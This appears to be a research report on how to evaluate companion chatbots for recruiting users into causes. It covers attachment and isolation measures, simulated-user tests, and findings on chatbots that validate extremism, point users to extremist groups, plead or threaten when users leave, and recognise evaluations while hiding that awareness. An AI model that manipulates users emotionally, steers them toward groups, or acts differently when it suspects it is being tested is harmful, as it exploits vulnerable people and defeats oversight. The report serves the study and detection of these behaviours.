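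The term "attachment" is harder to apply because it has a strict psychological sense, which *Human-AI attachment* sets out. A person seeks to be near an attachment figure, suffers when separated from them, turns to them for comfort in distress (a safe haven), and gains the confidence to explore from them (a secure base). Liking a chatbot or occasionally missing it falls well short of this. In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, Lakhan (2026) accepts that people may seek comfort from an AI and feel distress at losing it, but considers the evidence for a secure base tentative. In *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026), Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues interviewed 12 users of the companion app Replika and found that they benefited emotionally without expecting anything mutual, which fits poorly with theories based on give and take.

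An evaluator of recruitment can mostly avoid this dispute, because a recruiter only needs a bond strong enough that people act on a request, whether or not it counts as attachment. It is safer to report a "bond score" and check whether people with higher scores comply more often.

That check fails if the bond scale includes an item about influence. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* measured intimacy with a counselling chatbot using four items, including one on whether participants believed the chatbot could influence their behaviour. If an evaluator used this scale to predict influence, part of any correlation would come from asking about influence twice. Leaving out that item would avoid the problem.

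Scales with similar names may measure different things. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, compared ten instruments and found that some measure loss of control, some emotional closeness and others delegation of tasks. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it as a relationship, while the other five used an addiction framework. Ines could score low on an addiction scale because her use never disrupts her work, and still be willing to hand over $200.

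Yan also found little evidence that the scales measure the same thing in different countries or on different platforms. A long study has the same problem over time, because someone who has spent three months with a companion may mean something different by "close" than she did at the start.

### Measuring isolation

Loneliness is a feeling, whereas social encapsulation is a pattern of contact, so an evaluation that measures only loneliness could miss a companion that relieves it while replacing other people. On the widely used three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated. Each answer scores from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total between 3 and 9. Yan describes an intervention in which loneliness declined after people used a social chatbot for a short time. If Ines's score fell from 8 to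 4 between January and March, it would look like an improvement even though she had stopped going to dinner.

The short Lubben Social Network Scale comes closer to measuring encapsulation. Its six questions cover how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least monthly, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and a total below 12 suggests a risk of isolation. James Lubben designed the scale for older people, and its broad answer categories can hide a change, since a person who goes from eight friends to five would still give the same answer.

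Lakhan describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which includes a set of questions on using AI in place of human contact. In the studies behind the scale, loneliness was related to the answers to these questions but not to overall attachment. An evaluator interested in encapsulation should therefore report the score on these questions separately, because the total could hide it.

An evaluator can ask participants to list their confidants to learn who might contradict the chatbot. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked people to name those with whom they discussed important matters over the past six months. An evaluator could tell participants that they may also name chatbots, then ask how often they talked to each confidant and whether each knows about the movement. The news site Silicon Canals reports a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in four countries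 in which 20.94% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets, so a list restricted to humans could omit a participant's most important confidant.

Such lists are sensitive to how interviewers ask for them. The 2004 General Social Survey seemed to show a steep rise in Americans with no confidants, but Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin later traced much of it to differences between interviewers. A written form with fixed wording avoids some of this problem, although people may still name fewer friends once they learn that each name leads to more questions.

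### An encapsulation index

A simple index of encapsulation divides weekly hours with the chatbot by weekly hours with the chatbot and people together:

encapsulation = chatbot hours / (chatbot hours + hours with people)

Suppose that in January Ines spends 10 hours a week talking with people and 2 with the app. Her index is 2/12, or 17%. By March she spends 6 hours a week with people and 9 with the app, and her index is 9/15, or 60%.

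Most of this rise comes from the extra time with the app. If she had kept all 10 hours with people, the index would have reached 9/19, or 47%. If she had lost the 4 hours with people but kept the app at 2 hours, it would have reached only 2/8, or 25%. An evaluator should always report both hour totals with the percentage, because someone who spends 20 hours with people and 20 with a chatbot scores 50%, the same as someone who spends one hour with each.

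The index weights all conversation equally, so an hour of small talk at work counts as much as an hour about a death in the family. A second version could count only the time in which the person confides something. If Ines confides in people for 1 of the 6 hours she spends talking with them, and in the app for 6 of the 9 hours she spends talking with it, the app's share is 6/7, or 86%. Its share is 100% for conversation about the movement, which she has mentioned only to the app.

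It also can't show whether she was already withdrawing. Her time with people might have fallen from 14 hours to 10 in the two months before she installed the app, in which case 6 hours in March would roughly continue that decline. *Living with AI Companions* had the same problem. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, but the researchers had not recorded in-person time at the start. Several weeks of diaries before people start using the chatbot would show the earlier trend, but showing that the chatbot caused a change also requires a comparison group.

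The worst error occurs when recruitment succeeds. Once Ines joins the movement, she might spend 5 hours a week with its members, on top of her 9 with the app and 6 with other people. Counting the members as ordinary company lowers her index from 60% to 45% (9/20), even though the movement now takes up more of her social time. Social encapsulation concerns contact with the source of influence, which now includes the members. Adding their hours to the app's gives an index of 70% (14/20).

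The app logs use to the minute, although it may count time when it was open but unused, while hours with people usually come from memory. Short diary entries at random times of day reduce this mismatch, and they can also record whether the person was confiding in someone.

### From belief to action

To measure belief, an evaluator can ask people to rate a set of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For Ines, one statement might be "Private savings take something from people not yet born", and another might be that everyone has a right to save as much as they can. The evaluator reverses the score on the second by subtracting it from 8. Someone who answers 6 to both then gets 6 and 2, which average to a neutral 4.

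Repeating the same statements every week would reveal what the study is about, and some people would then give the answers they think the researchers want. Mixing in statements on unrelated topics helps hide the purpose. Some of these should be about causes the chatbot never raises, so the evaluator can see whether the person has become more agreeable in general.

Stated intentions lie between belief and action. Sophia Moskalenko and Clark McCauley's Activism and Radicalism Intention Scales measure how far people agree that they would join an organisation that fights for their group's rights, give it money, volunteer for it or travel to a rally for it. A second set of items covers breaking the law and violence. People can agree with any of these items without having to do anything, so high scores should count as weaker evidence than a small real donation.

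Observed behaviour can be measured without a rating scale, but interpreting it requires comparisons. Suppose 30% of users sign up for the movement's newsletter when their companion chatbot suggests it. If 28% also sign up for an animal shelter's newsletter when the chatbot suggests that, they are mostly doing it a favour and feel no special commitment to the movement. If only 10% sign up for the movement's newsletter when an ordinary email suggests it, the chatbot increases sign-ups, either through the relationship or because people notice its messages more.

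A small request can also change the response to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign on the same subject. An evaluator who makes the newsletter request before the $200 appeal is therefore partly testing this effect. Skipping the newsletter request for some participants would show how much it contributed.

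Evaluators should score a person's sacrifices relative to what that person has. They can record money given as a share of spare income, hours spent as a share of free time, and whether the person asked anyone else to join. Inviting a friend costs no money, but it risks embarrassment and would also spread the movement.

To test whether changes in belief and action persist, the evaluator has to take the chatbot away and measure both again. Losing the chatbot can affect the answers. Lakhan describes how users reported sadness and a sense of losing a friend or partner after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and after OpenAI replaced a familiar ChatGPT model with GPT-5 in 2025. In the first week, a participant might keep a belief because it is what remains of the relationship, or reject it out of anger. A second measurement some months later is more informative, provided the evaluator also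 records whether the participant has met the movement's members in the meantime.

### Recruitment and legitimate influence

Suppose Ines's app had openly belonged to a food bank, and by March she was volunteering there on Saturdays. She could score the same as before on all seven outcomes. The food bank would have recruited her, and few people would object. Advice and therapy usually differ in outcome too, because they are meant to serve the person's own goals and need not lead her to act for any cause. But a therapist could also push a doctrine, so the evaluator has to examine how the influence worked.

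An evaluator should first check whether the user knew the aim, by comparing what the chatbot and its operator told her with the operator's standing instructions to the model. Timing also matters, because if she learned in March rather than January that the movement owns the app, she had already told it about her father by then. Disclosure makes influence more honest but, as the experiment with warning labels suggests, doesn't necessarily weaken it. In a case of drift, there may be no hidden aim to disclose, so an evaluator can't conclude much from finding no concealment.

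A chatbot can also threaten to withdraw the relationship. It might tell Ines that it isn't sure they can stay close if she doesn't come to the meeting. Threats can also be implicit, so the evaluator should check whether the chatbot becomes colder after a refusal. Raters can score the warmth of its replies without knowing which came before the refusal and which came after. A good therapist stays just as attentive when a client rejects a suggestion, and an honest campaigner may stop trying to persuade someone but doesn't make friendship depend on their agreeing.

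Another measure is how the app treats outside views. When Ines mentions that a friend finds the movement absurd, the app can answer the friend's objection, suggest that Ines hear more from the friend, or tell Ines that the friend has never understood her. Advice to avoid a particular person isn't enough to fail this test. A therapist may support a client who leaves a violent partner, but would have no reason to stop her from asking her sister or another therapist about the decision.

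Finally, the evaluator can ask later whether the person endorses the change, ideally some months after contact with the chatbot has ended and once she knows who ran it and what they wanted. This is the weakest of the four criteria. Converts tend to retell their past in light of what they now believe, and someone who has given away $200 has a motive to believe it was well spent. People also regret decisions they made on honest advice. If the operator hid its aim and Ines is still happy in the movement a year later, her happiness matters, but it doesn't make the concealment legitimate.

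## Testing models with scripted and simulated users

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a chatbot before testing it with volunteers. The cheapest method uses a simulated user, a language model or script that plays the human side of the conversation. A script sends the same messages whatever the chatbot replies. A language model told to act like a particular person adapts to the replies, which makes the conversation more natural but harder to repeat. Neither approach puts participants at risk, and the evaluator can simulate Ines's three months of conversation a hundred times.

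Tests with scripted or simulated users measure only the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it disparages the user's friends, returns to a doctrine the user has dropped, asks the user to act on it or turns cold when the user refuses. They can't detect recruitment itself, because no real person is involved who could grow fond of the chatbot, change their mind or give money.

### Setting up the test

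The evaluator first chooses which case to test, because that determines where to mention the savings movement. The evaluator puts it in the standing instructions to test a recruiting operator, or in the simulated user's messages to test drift, and leaves it out of both to test for an aim of the model's own.

The next step is to write the user profiles. A profile for Ines would include her move, her father's death, her friends and her views on savings as of January. It would also set out when she reveals each fact and when she objects. Other profiles might describe someone with a large family nearby or someone who dislikes the movement from the start.

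The way a user expresses a belief may affect a model's response as much as the belief itself. In *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, Diverting Hate, a nonprofit that works against online radicalisation, tried four scripted male users on three companion apps. When one of the men said that women were incapable of real loyalty, the app Kindroid called his view "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He then said that this was the only place where nobody would call him a misogynist, and Kindroid told him he was just lonely. Diverting Hate concludes that the apps stop resisting once a user presents his belief as a hurt. But comforting a lonely man is different from agreeing with him, and Kindroid may have softened because the hurt version came later in the conversation. An evaluator could separate the effect of phrasing from that of timing by having half the scripted users state the belief plainly and half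 present it as a hurt, all at the same point in the conversation.

The evaluator then sets the number of sessions and decides what the chatbot remembers between them. Ines's story might become 12 weekly sessions of 20 messages each. A companion app manages the chatbot's memory itself, but an evaluator who uses an API, which lets software send messages directly to the model, often has to supply the history each time.

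Testing a model through its app is slower than testing it through the API, but the results can differ greatly. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues gave the ChatGPT app and the API the same 14 opening prompts, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. With the older model, ChatGPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so evaluators can't correct for the difference by assuming that the app is always safer.

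Matched controls come next. Each one changes a single feature of the test and keeps the rest the same.

| What the evaluator changes | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept, or wiped before each session | The user's script | Remembering the user changes how the chatbot treats her |
| The savings movement, or an animal shelter | Profile and timing | The chatbot favours one cause rather than encouraging any interest |
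| Weeks of confiding, or weeks of small talk | The final message | Earlier confidences change the reply |
| Instructions to recruit, or none | Profile and opening messages | The operator's instruction has an effect |

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) developed a way to control for a user's earlier confidences. They graded messages by how much the user revealed, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. Then they gave models final messages of matched depth after different conversation histories. One comparison was between users who had opened up gradually and users who had been vulnerable throughout. They built 42 personas from six topics, such as family and career, and seven emotional patterns, such as fear of abandonment. A checking program rejected messages that missed the intended depth, and the message generator could make up to 12 attempts.

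The earlier history changed the replies, especially whether a model accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. The total amount of deep disclosure mattered more than its order or its deepest moment. After four shallow messages, most of the differences were smaller but still detectable. If companion apps behave the same way, what Ines said about her father in January could affect how the app answers a question about savings in March. However, Kwok and colleagues tested only single conversations, so they can't show whether the effect would last for weeks or persist after the history is condensed into a memory summary.

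They also compared eight models with people who gave emotional support in recorded conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed most consistently from the human supporters when the person seeking help became more guarded again. A recruiter's behaviour at that moment is especially revealing, so the user should pull back in some of the profiles.

### Coding the replies

The evaluator turns transcripts into data by labeling replies with codes, each defined clearly enough for a stranger to apply. A code for discouraging outside contact might include "Your friends will never hear you the way I do" but exclude advice to skip one dinner because the user is exhausted. The coders shouldn't know which condition a reply came from, and shuffling the replies helps keep them from expecting later ones to be worse. For some codes, they also need to see the surrounding messages. For example,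 "I understand" may be fine after a story about a funeral but alarming after the user describes a plan to stop seeing a sister.

Two people should code at least a sample independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each coder flags 5 replies out of 100, and only 1 of these is the same. They agree on 92 replies, the 1 that both flagged and the 91 that neither did. But coders who flagged 5 replies each at random would agree on 90.5% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

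kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these coders hardly agreed on what they were looking for.

Long tests produce too many replies for people to read, so evaluators often use another language model as a grader. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade the same conversations for eight behaviours. The two assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for overall good and bad behaviour. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other assistant, and the main results were the same whoever did the grading.

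This is encouraging, but it doesn't make the model's grades correct. A grader that applies the same rule every time will tend to agree with each person better than two inconsistent people agree with each other, even if its rule is slightly wrong. GPT-5 was also grading chatbots from its own developer, OpenAI, and might miss the same faults they do. Kwok and colleagues reduced this risk by using a panel of three graders from different developers. An evaluator can also add replies written to contain a known fault, such as a subtle request for money, and count how many the grader misses.

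### Ten chatbots and hateful ideas

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, ran a large test of this kind with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and published it in July 2026. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested six mainstream general-purpose chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI), three companion chatbots (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), and Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right.

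The test covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, each in three phases. The user was curious or aggrieved in the first phase, held extremist views in the second, and wanted to act on them in the third. Two analysts each held one conversation for every combination of topic and phase, which made 18 conversations per chatbot. Each conversation had ten prompts, and the study produced about 1,800 replies across all the chatbots.

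The analysts sorted replies into types, such as rebuttal and uncritical validation, and scored their risk from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the reply clearly rejected the harmful premise, 4 meant it clearly reinforced a harmful belief, and 5 meant it endorsed or facilitated harm. Each analyst scored their own conversation and the other's without seeing the other's scores, and they then met to settle their differences. The study does not report how often they agreed before meeting.

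Arya gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180, meaning that at least one analyst scored each of them 4 or 5. The nine mainstream chatbots together gave 54 out of 1,620, or one in 30. Unlike them, Arya often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. Dukić and colleagues attribute this to a system designed to reinforce a particular worldview, which makes Arya an example of the operator's case, while the mainstream results are more relevant to drift.

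The result most relevant to recruitment is the analysts' count of high-risk replies that directed the user to an extremist group or encouraged him to form one. Arya did this in 45 replies, a quarter of its total. The mainstream chatbots did it in nine, or one reply in 180, and five of those came from Gemini. Eight of the nine were in conversations about misogyny, where replies pointed users to communities such as Men Going Their Own Way, a movement of men who avoid relationships with women. Such replies could lead a user to a human group, which a chatbot can't provide by itself. However, users in the acting phase had asked what they should do, so the count doesn't show how often a chatbot would suggest a group without being asked.

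Companion chatbots had an average risk of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the mainstream general-purpose chatbots, and produced 33 of the 54 high-risk replies. But Nomi produced 22 of those 33, and Gemini gave more high-risk replies than Replika and Character.ai combined. Character.ai's average risk of 1.6 was also lower than Gemini's 1.9. Dukić and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of chatbot statistically significant but advise caution because they tested so few chatbots. If each of the nine products is treated as a single observation, the difference is just short of the usual threshold for significance.

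Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers set up the companions' characters to act as friends who were, among other things, "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal". A character with those traits might well challenge a user less, whichever company made it. Giving the same description to ChatGPT and Claude, and a neutral one to Nomi, would help show whether the risk came from the product or the persona.

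Claude had the lowest average risk, 1.1, and gave no high-risk replies. Dukić and colleagues describe it as the only model that consistently de-escalated. The evidence for de-escalation comes from reading the replies, because Claude's score started so close to the minimum of 1 that it could barely fall. In one conversation, Claude identified where the user's ideas were leading and encouraged him to talk to people he trusted. ChatGPT also gave no high-risk replies, though its score rose by 0.3 over the conversation.

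### Did the chatbots get worse, or did the prompts get harder?

Average risk among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 and Replika's by 0.8, so these two account for about half of the total increase. Claude's score did not change.

ISD's design can't establish that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Only the first two prompts were the same for every chatbot. After that, the analysts worked from a loose script, and ISD asked them to write their own prompts where they noticed harmful framing, validation or inconsistent reasoning. A chatbot whose safeguards slipped slightly would therefore face prompts aimed at that weakness. The number of high-risk replies began to rise at the fourth prompt, soon after the analysts started improvising.

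Average risk was 1.8 when the user was curious, 1.6 when he was convinced and 1.7 when he wanted to act. More extreme users didn't generally get riskier replies, which counts against the idea that more extreme prompts explain the whole increase. But a prompt can be effective without being extreme. An analyst may get further by politely quoting a chatbot's earlier concession back to it than by demanding action.

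To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could take the tenth prompt from each conversation and send it to a fresh copy of the chatbot as a first message, with any missing context filled in neutrally. If the fresh copy gives an equally risky reply, the prompt explains the risk. If only the chatbot with the long history does, the conversation has changed its behaviour. The evaluator could also repeat the opening prompt at the end, or put a fixed set of prompts in a different random order for each conversation. Fixed prompts would lose some of the realism of a skilled human questioner, so it makes sense to run tests with both.

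### Counting conversations, not replies

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it is continuing, so 180 replies from one chatbot are not 180 separate results. A chatbot that has agreed with the user three times is more likely to agree a fourth time. Among the mainstream chatbots, about 20% of all replies uncritically validated the user, but 39% of those replies were followed by another of the same type. Some of this difference arises because the figures combine several products. A chatbot such as Nomi, which validated the user in nearly half its replies, would often do so twice in a row by chance.

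The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs. For conversations with m replies each, and a correlation of ρ between replies in the same conversation, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. It estimates how many independent replies would carry the same information. If the correlation is 0.5, ten replies per conversation give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so ISD's 180 replies per chatbot have an effective sample size of about 33. If the analysts had instead held 36 conversations of five replies, the design effect would have been 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the effective sample size would have been 60. The 0.5 is an assumption, and an evaluator should estimate the correlation from the data. If it were 0.2, ISD's 180 replies would have an effective sample size of about 64.

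Lengthening the conversations adds little information. With 18 conversations and a correlation of 0.5 between replies in the same conversation, the effective sample size cannot exceed 36, even if each conversation runs to a thousand replies. Testing a long relationship requires long conversations anyway, so the evaluator has to run more of them.

Nomi gave high-risk replies 12% of the time. If all 180 replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, would be about 7% to 17%. With an effective sample of 33, it is roughly 1% to 23%. ChatGPT and Claude gave no high-risk replies, but they could have a true rate of up to about 9% and still give none in a sample that small.

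The simplest remedy is to calculate one result for each conversation before making comparisons. The evaluator might record the average risk, the change from the first reply to the last, or whether the chatbot ever asked the user to attend a meeting. Kirgis and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the variation between conversations, and Kwok and colleagues averaged the three conversations they ran for each persona before running their main tests. If one profile appears in many conversations, those conversations may also resemble each other, and adding more of them provides little information about how the chatbot treats other kinds of people.

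### Ready-made benchmarks

A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test items with a scoring method, saves an evaluator some of this work. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts to elicit 31 behaviours connected with companionship. A grader marks each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than the other kinds in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). But a warm reply to one prompt might be appropriate, and separate prompts can't show how a chatbot uses a bond once it has formed. *INTIMA* therefore suits the start of an evaluation, to find out which models invite closeness.

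Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests whether a chatbot encourages delusions over 20 turns. Another model, Kimi K2, plays the user in 30 conversations about subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness and grand theories. GPT-5 grades every reply on nine behaviours, including pushback, sycophancy, escalation and referral to outside help. Higher scores are safer. The Decoder reported that when the benchmark launched in August 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores mainly show how widely models can differ on the same test.

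An average can also hide when a behaviour occurs. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. Referrals that become rarer over a conversation are much less useful to someone who is growing more convinced of a belief.

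None of Spiral-Bench's nine behaviours concerns joining a group, paying money or bringing in a friend. A high score suggests that a chatbot is less likely to strengthen a belief through drift, but not that it would refuse an operator's instruction to recruit. An evaluator could keep the 20-turn format and add a cause, a group and a point at which the user asks how to get involved.

### Simulated people and compressed time

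A simulated Ines can write that she trusts the app and has sent the $200, but no bond has formed and no money has moved. What she writes depends largely on the evaluator's instructions. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes the benchmark's user as an open-minded "seeker" who is easily influenced and quick to trust, so a simulated user who adopts a belief is following her instructions. The evaluator should score what the chatbot says to her, and use her compliance only to find out what the chatbot says next.

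Formal models of belief have the same limitation. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief with a sycophantic chatbot. A simple calculation shows how repeated agreement can do this. Suppose a user gives her theory a 10% chance of being true and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement doubles her odds, so five agreements take them from 1:9 to 32:9, or about 78%. If the chatbot agrees with everything, its replies aren't evidence, but she doesn't know that. The calculation shows that a spiral is possible, but not how many people reason this way or how many would ask a friend after the second agreement.

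The choice of simulated user also affects how safe a chatbot appears. Claude 4 Sonnet did quite well with the simulated users in *AI-induced psychosis* but poorly on Spiral-Bench. Both results may be right, because the model may handle one kind of person better than another. To estimate risk in ordinary use, an evaluator needs user profiles in roughly the proportions found among real users, and real conversation logs to check that the simulated messages resemble real ones. Kirgis and colleagues had not calibrated their simulated user in this way. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still chatting, and ChatGPT-5 carried on as if this were plausible.

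A program can compress 12 weekly sessions into an afternoon by telling the chatbot between sessions that a week has passed. This tests how the model handles a long history, but it leaves out much of the product, such as the notification a user might get on a quiet Sunday. It also leaves out everything that would happen to a real Ines between sessions, such as a colleague inviting her to lunch.

The evaluator could instead keep a test account open for three months and have the simulated user log in every evening. This costs little more, but the company may update the model during that time. Kirgis and colleagues compared the API version of ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025. In August it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. An evaluator who saw such a change in a single account might attribute it to the relationship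 rather than the update. To distinguish the two, the evaluator could open a fresh account each month and send the same message from the fresh and long-running accounts on the same day. If the responses to both changed over time, the update was probably responsible, while a difference between the accounts would point to the accumulated history.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may recognise that its user is artificial and behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), discusses one measure of this from Anthropic's audit of its own model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says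 almost nothing about the size or direction of the resulting change in behaviour.

Reading a model's replies for signs of suspicion won't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor have been weakening in AISI's pre-release tests.

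Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. If this also holds for companions, tests with simulated users will tend to make them look safer than they are. This bias matters most for a model with an aim of its own, which would have a reason to hide that aim. It matters less for drift, where a model agrees out of habit, although a model that spots a test may still be more careful than usual.

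A recruiting reply in a test is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. Outside evaluators usually can't alter a model's awareness directly, but they can make a test harder to recognise. ISD's opening prompts were about hateful ideas, and few ordinary conversations start that way. Most sessions in a three-month test could be about dinner, work and bad sleep, with the movement coming up only occasionally. To check whether this helps, the evaluator could mix the simulated transcripts with real ones donated by users and ask the model to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, it is less likely to have recognised the test, though it might also be giving wrong answers deliberately.

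## Signs of recruitment-like behaviour in real use

Tests with simulated users show only what a chatbot will say, so to learn what happens to people, researchers have interviewed users, tried out commercial apps, run software over millions of conversation logs and read what users post online. Most of these studies look at one element of recruitment at a time, and their rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

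### Forming a bond

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. The participants included the woman whom Claude thanked as its partner in an essay.

Several users described the companion initiating romance or intimacy. A man using ChatGPT had set up a scene in which he and the character slept in separate rooms, but the character climbed into his bed. On Character.AI, where people can talk to characters written by other users, a character took a woman to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed to her. Companions also claimed to need their users. When a student told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A character on the Chinese app Maoxiang repeatedly asked its user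 whether she really loved him.

Someone who feels responsible for a companion has a reason to do what it asks, which would be useful to a recruiter. In these accounts, the companions asked for attention and reassurance, and Chen and Hiniker think such behaviour serves the product.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker found participants through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and by writing to people who had posted about their relationships. They also asked for screenshots of key moments, so uneventful conversations are probably missing.

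The best sources for rates are the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so someone who is merely fond of ChatGPT shouldn't count. An earlier analysis by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations also found little emotional use. According to The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*, emotional connections developed mainly in a small group of people who used the voice feature heavily. Both analyses cover a general-purpose assistant,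 and the share must be much higher on an app such as Replika, which people download to have a companion.

### Resisting departure

When people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, the app has a chance to persuade them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat logs, and more often in long conversations.

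They then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said it was leaving. Two coders judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
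| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

A public benefit corporation runs Flourish, a wellbeing app. The other five apps together gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 (37.4%). About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 13% described restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm.

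This count is somewhat broad because it includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which friends often say to each other. Without them, the rate would be roughly a quarter. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A character written to be jealous may try to keep the user from leaving because that is its role, so the differences between apps could partly be due to the characters picked on each.

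To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. If the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. If it pleaded that it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93. The ratios are large because almost nobody stays after a neutral reply, but the longest average delay was under two minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and many people were just being polite.

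Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and guilt explained none of the effects. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, that reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Because it works on near strangers, an evaluator shouldn't treat it as a sign of relational persuasion. Guilt might matter more after a year of nightly conversation, but neither experiment could test this.

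Pleading can also drive users away from the app. De Freitas and colleagues showed another group the same replies and asked, on a 100-point scale, whether they would consider giving up the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea and 74 after the grabbed arm, but only 43 after the "one more thing" reply. A competent recruiter would presumably avoid the replies that look worst in a transcript.

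The pleas can be much harsher within an established relationship. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a real person. Another user had based the companion on a possessive character from a book the participant hadn't read, so the threat probably came more from that character than from any plan by the company.

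*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a second paper about the same 16 people, reports that seven had broken up with a companion and five of those had gone back. Even though people can leave a chatbot by deleting an app, they may not stay away for long. But those who explained their return mostly spoke of loneliness, and one came back after about a year, so these returns don't show that the companions' pleas to stay had worked. Users can also feel guilty about leaving without the chatbot prompting them. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion if the two could no longer talk.

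### Displacing other people

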